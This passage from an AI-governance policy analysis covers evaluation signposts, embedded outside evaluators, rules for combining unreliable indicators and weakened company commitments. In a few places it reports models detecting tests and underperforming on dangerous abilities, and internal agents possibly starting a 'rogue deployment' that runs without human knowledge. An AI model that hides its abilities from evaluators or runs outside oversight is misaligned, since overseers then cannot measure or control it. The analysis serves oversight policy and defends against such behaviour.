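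Companies and models can also distort a signpost's readings. Sarma and colleagues recall that Meta submitted a specially tuned version of Llama 4 to a public leaderboard. Models that detect tests are a more serious problem, because they could underperform on a dangerous ability and keep the reading below the level that triggers a change of plan. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), reports more signs that the model detected when it was being evaluated.

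Outside evaluators working inside the companies can reduce the secrecy. METR took no payment from Anthropic, could publish its main conclusions freely, and had the right to disclose that the company had redacted evidence. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff would get access similar to an employee's. The company can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. In November, OpenAI announced an agreement with four outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.

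These arrangements let a government base a trigger on the evaluators' conclusion without seeing the evidence behind it. But waiting a few weeks for publication would use up much of the warning time, and access depends on the companies' consent. Governments could avoid the wait by asking for confidential briefings as soon as the evaluators reach a conclusion.

### Combining unreliable signposts

Sarma and colleagues recommend several imperfect indicators over a single definitive one. The invented example shows why the rule for combining them matters. Suppose the government starts with programme X and will switch to Y if the signposts point to S6. Y lowers the risk by 15 points in S6 but raises it by about 9 points on average elsewhere, so false alarms are costly. Each of three independent signposts has a 70% chance of crossing its trigger in S6 and a 10% chance in any other scenario. If the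 switch always comes early enough for Y to work fully, the results are:

| The government switches when | Chance of switching in S6 | Chance of a false alarm elsewhere | Overall chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| never | 0% | 0% | 9.95% |
| any signpost crosses its trigger | 97% | 27% | 9.8% |
| at least two do | 78% | 3% | 8.4% |
| all three do | 34% | 0.1% | 9.2% |

Requiring two signposts works best here. If the response were only extra testing, one signpost would be enough, because a false alarm would do little harm. But three signposts that all rely on Anthropic's figures would not be independent, and a single error in those figures could make all three wrong.

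### Harms that come without warning

Some catastrophes would give no usable signal. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge. A trigger tied to a model's public release would come too late for such a deployment.

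Testing a model before its developer uses it internally would help, as long as the model does not hide what it can do. If the first clear evidence of a danger could be the disaster itself, a government has to put protection in place beforehand and pay for it even if the danger never appears. Adaptive planning therefore saves money only on measures that can safely be delayed until warning signs appear.

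### Commitments that can be loosened

A company can also move a threshold when a model approaches it. Mengesha and colleagues find that commercial pressure tends to override voluntary restraint when nobody verifies or enforces the commitments. A developer can revise its own terms substantially, as Anthropic did in February when it made any slowdown conditional on what rivals do.

Banning all revisions would be a mistake, because early thresholds may be badly chosen. The Environment Agency changed its deadlines too, and gave its reasons. A rule could let companies tighten a threshold immediately but require outside approval and published reasons before they loosen one. The law could also treat missing data as a crossed threshold, so a company that stopped reporting or withdrew its evaluators' access would face the same safeguards as one whose model failed the test.
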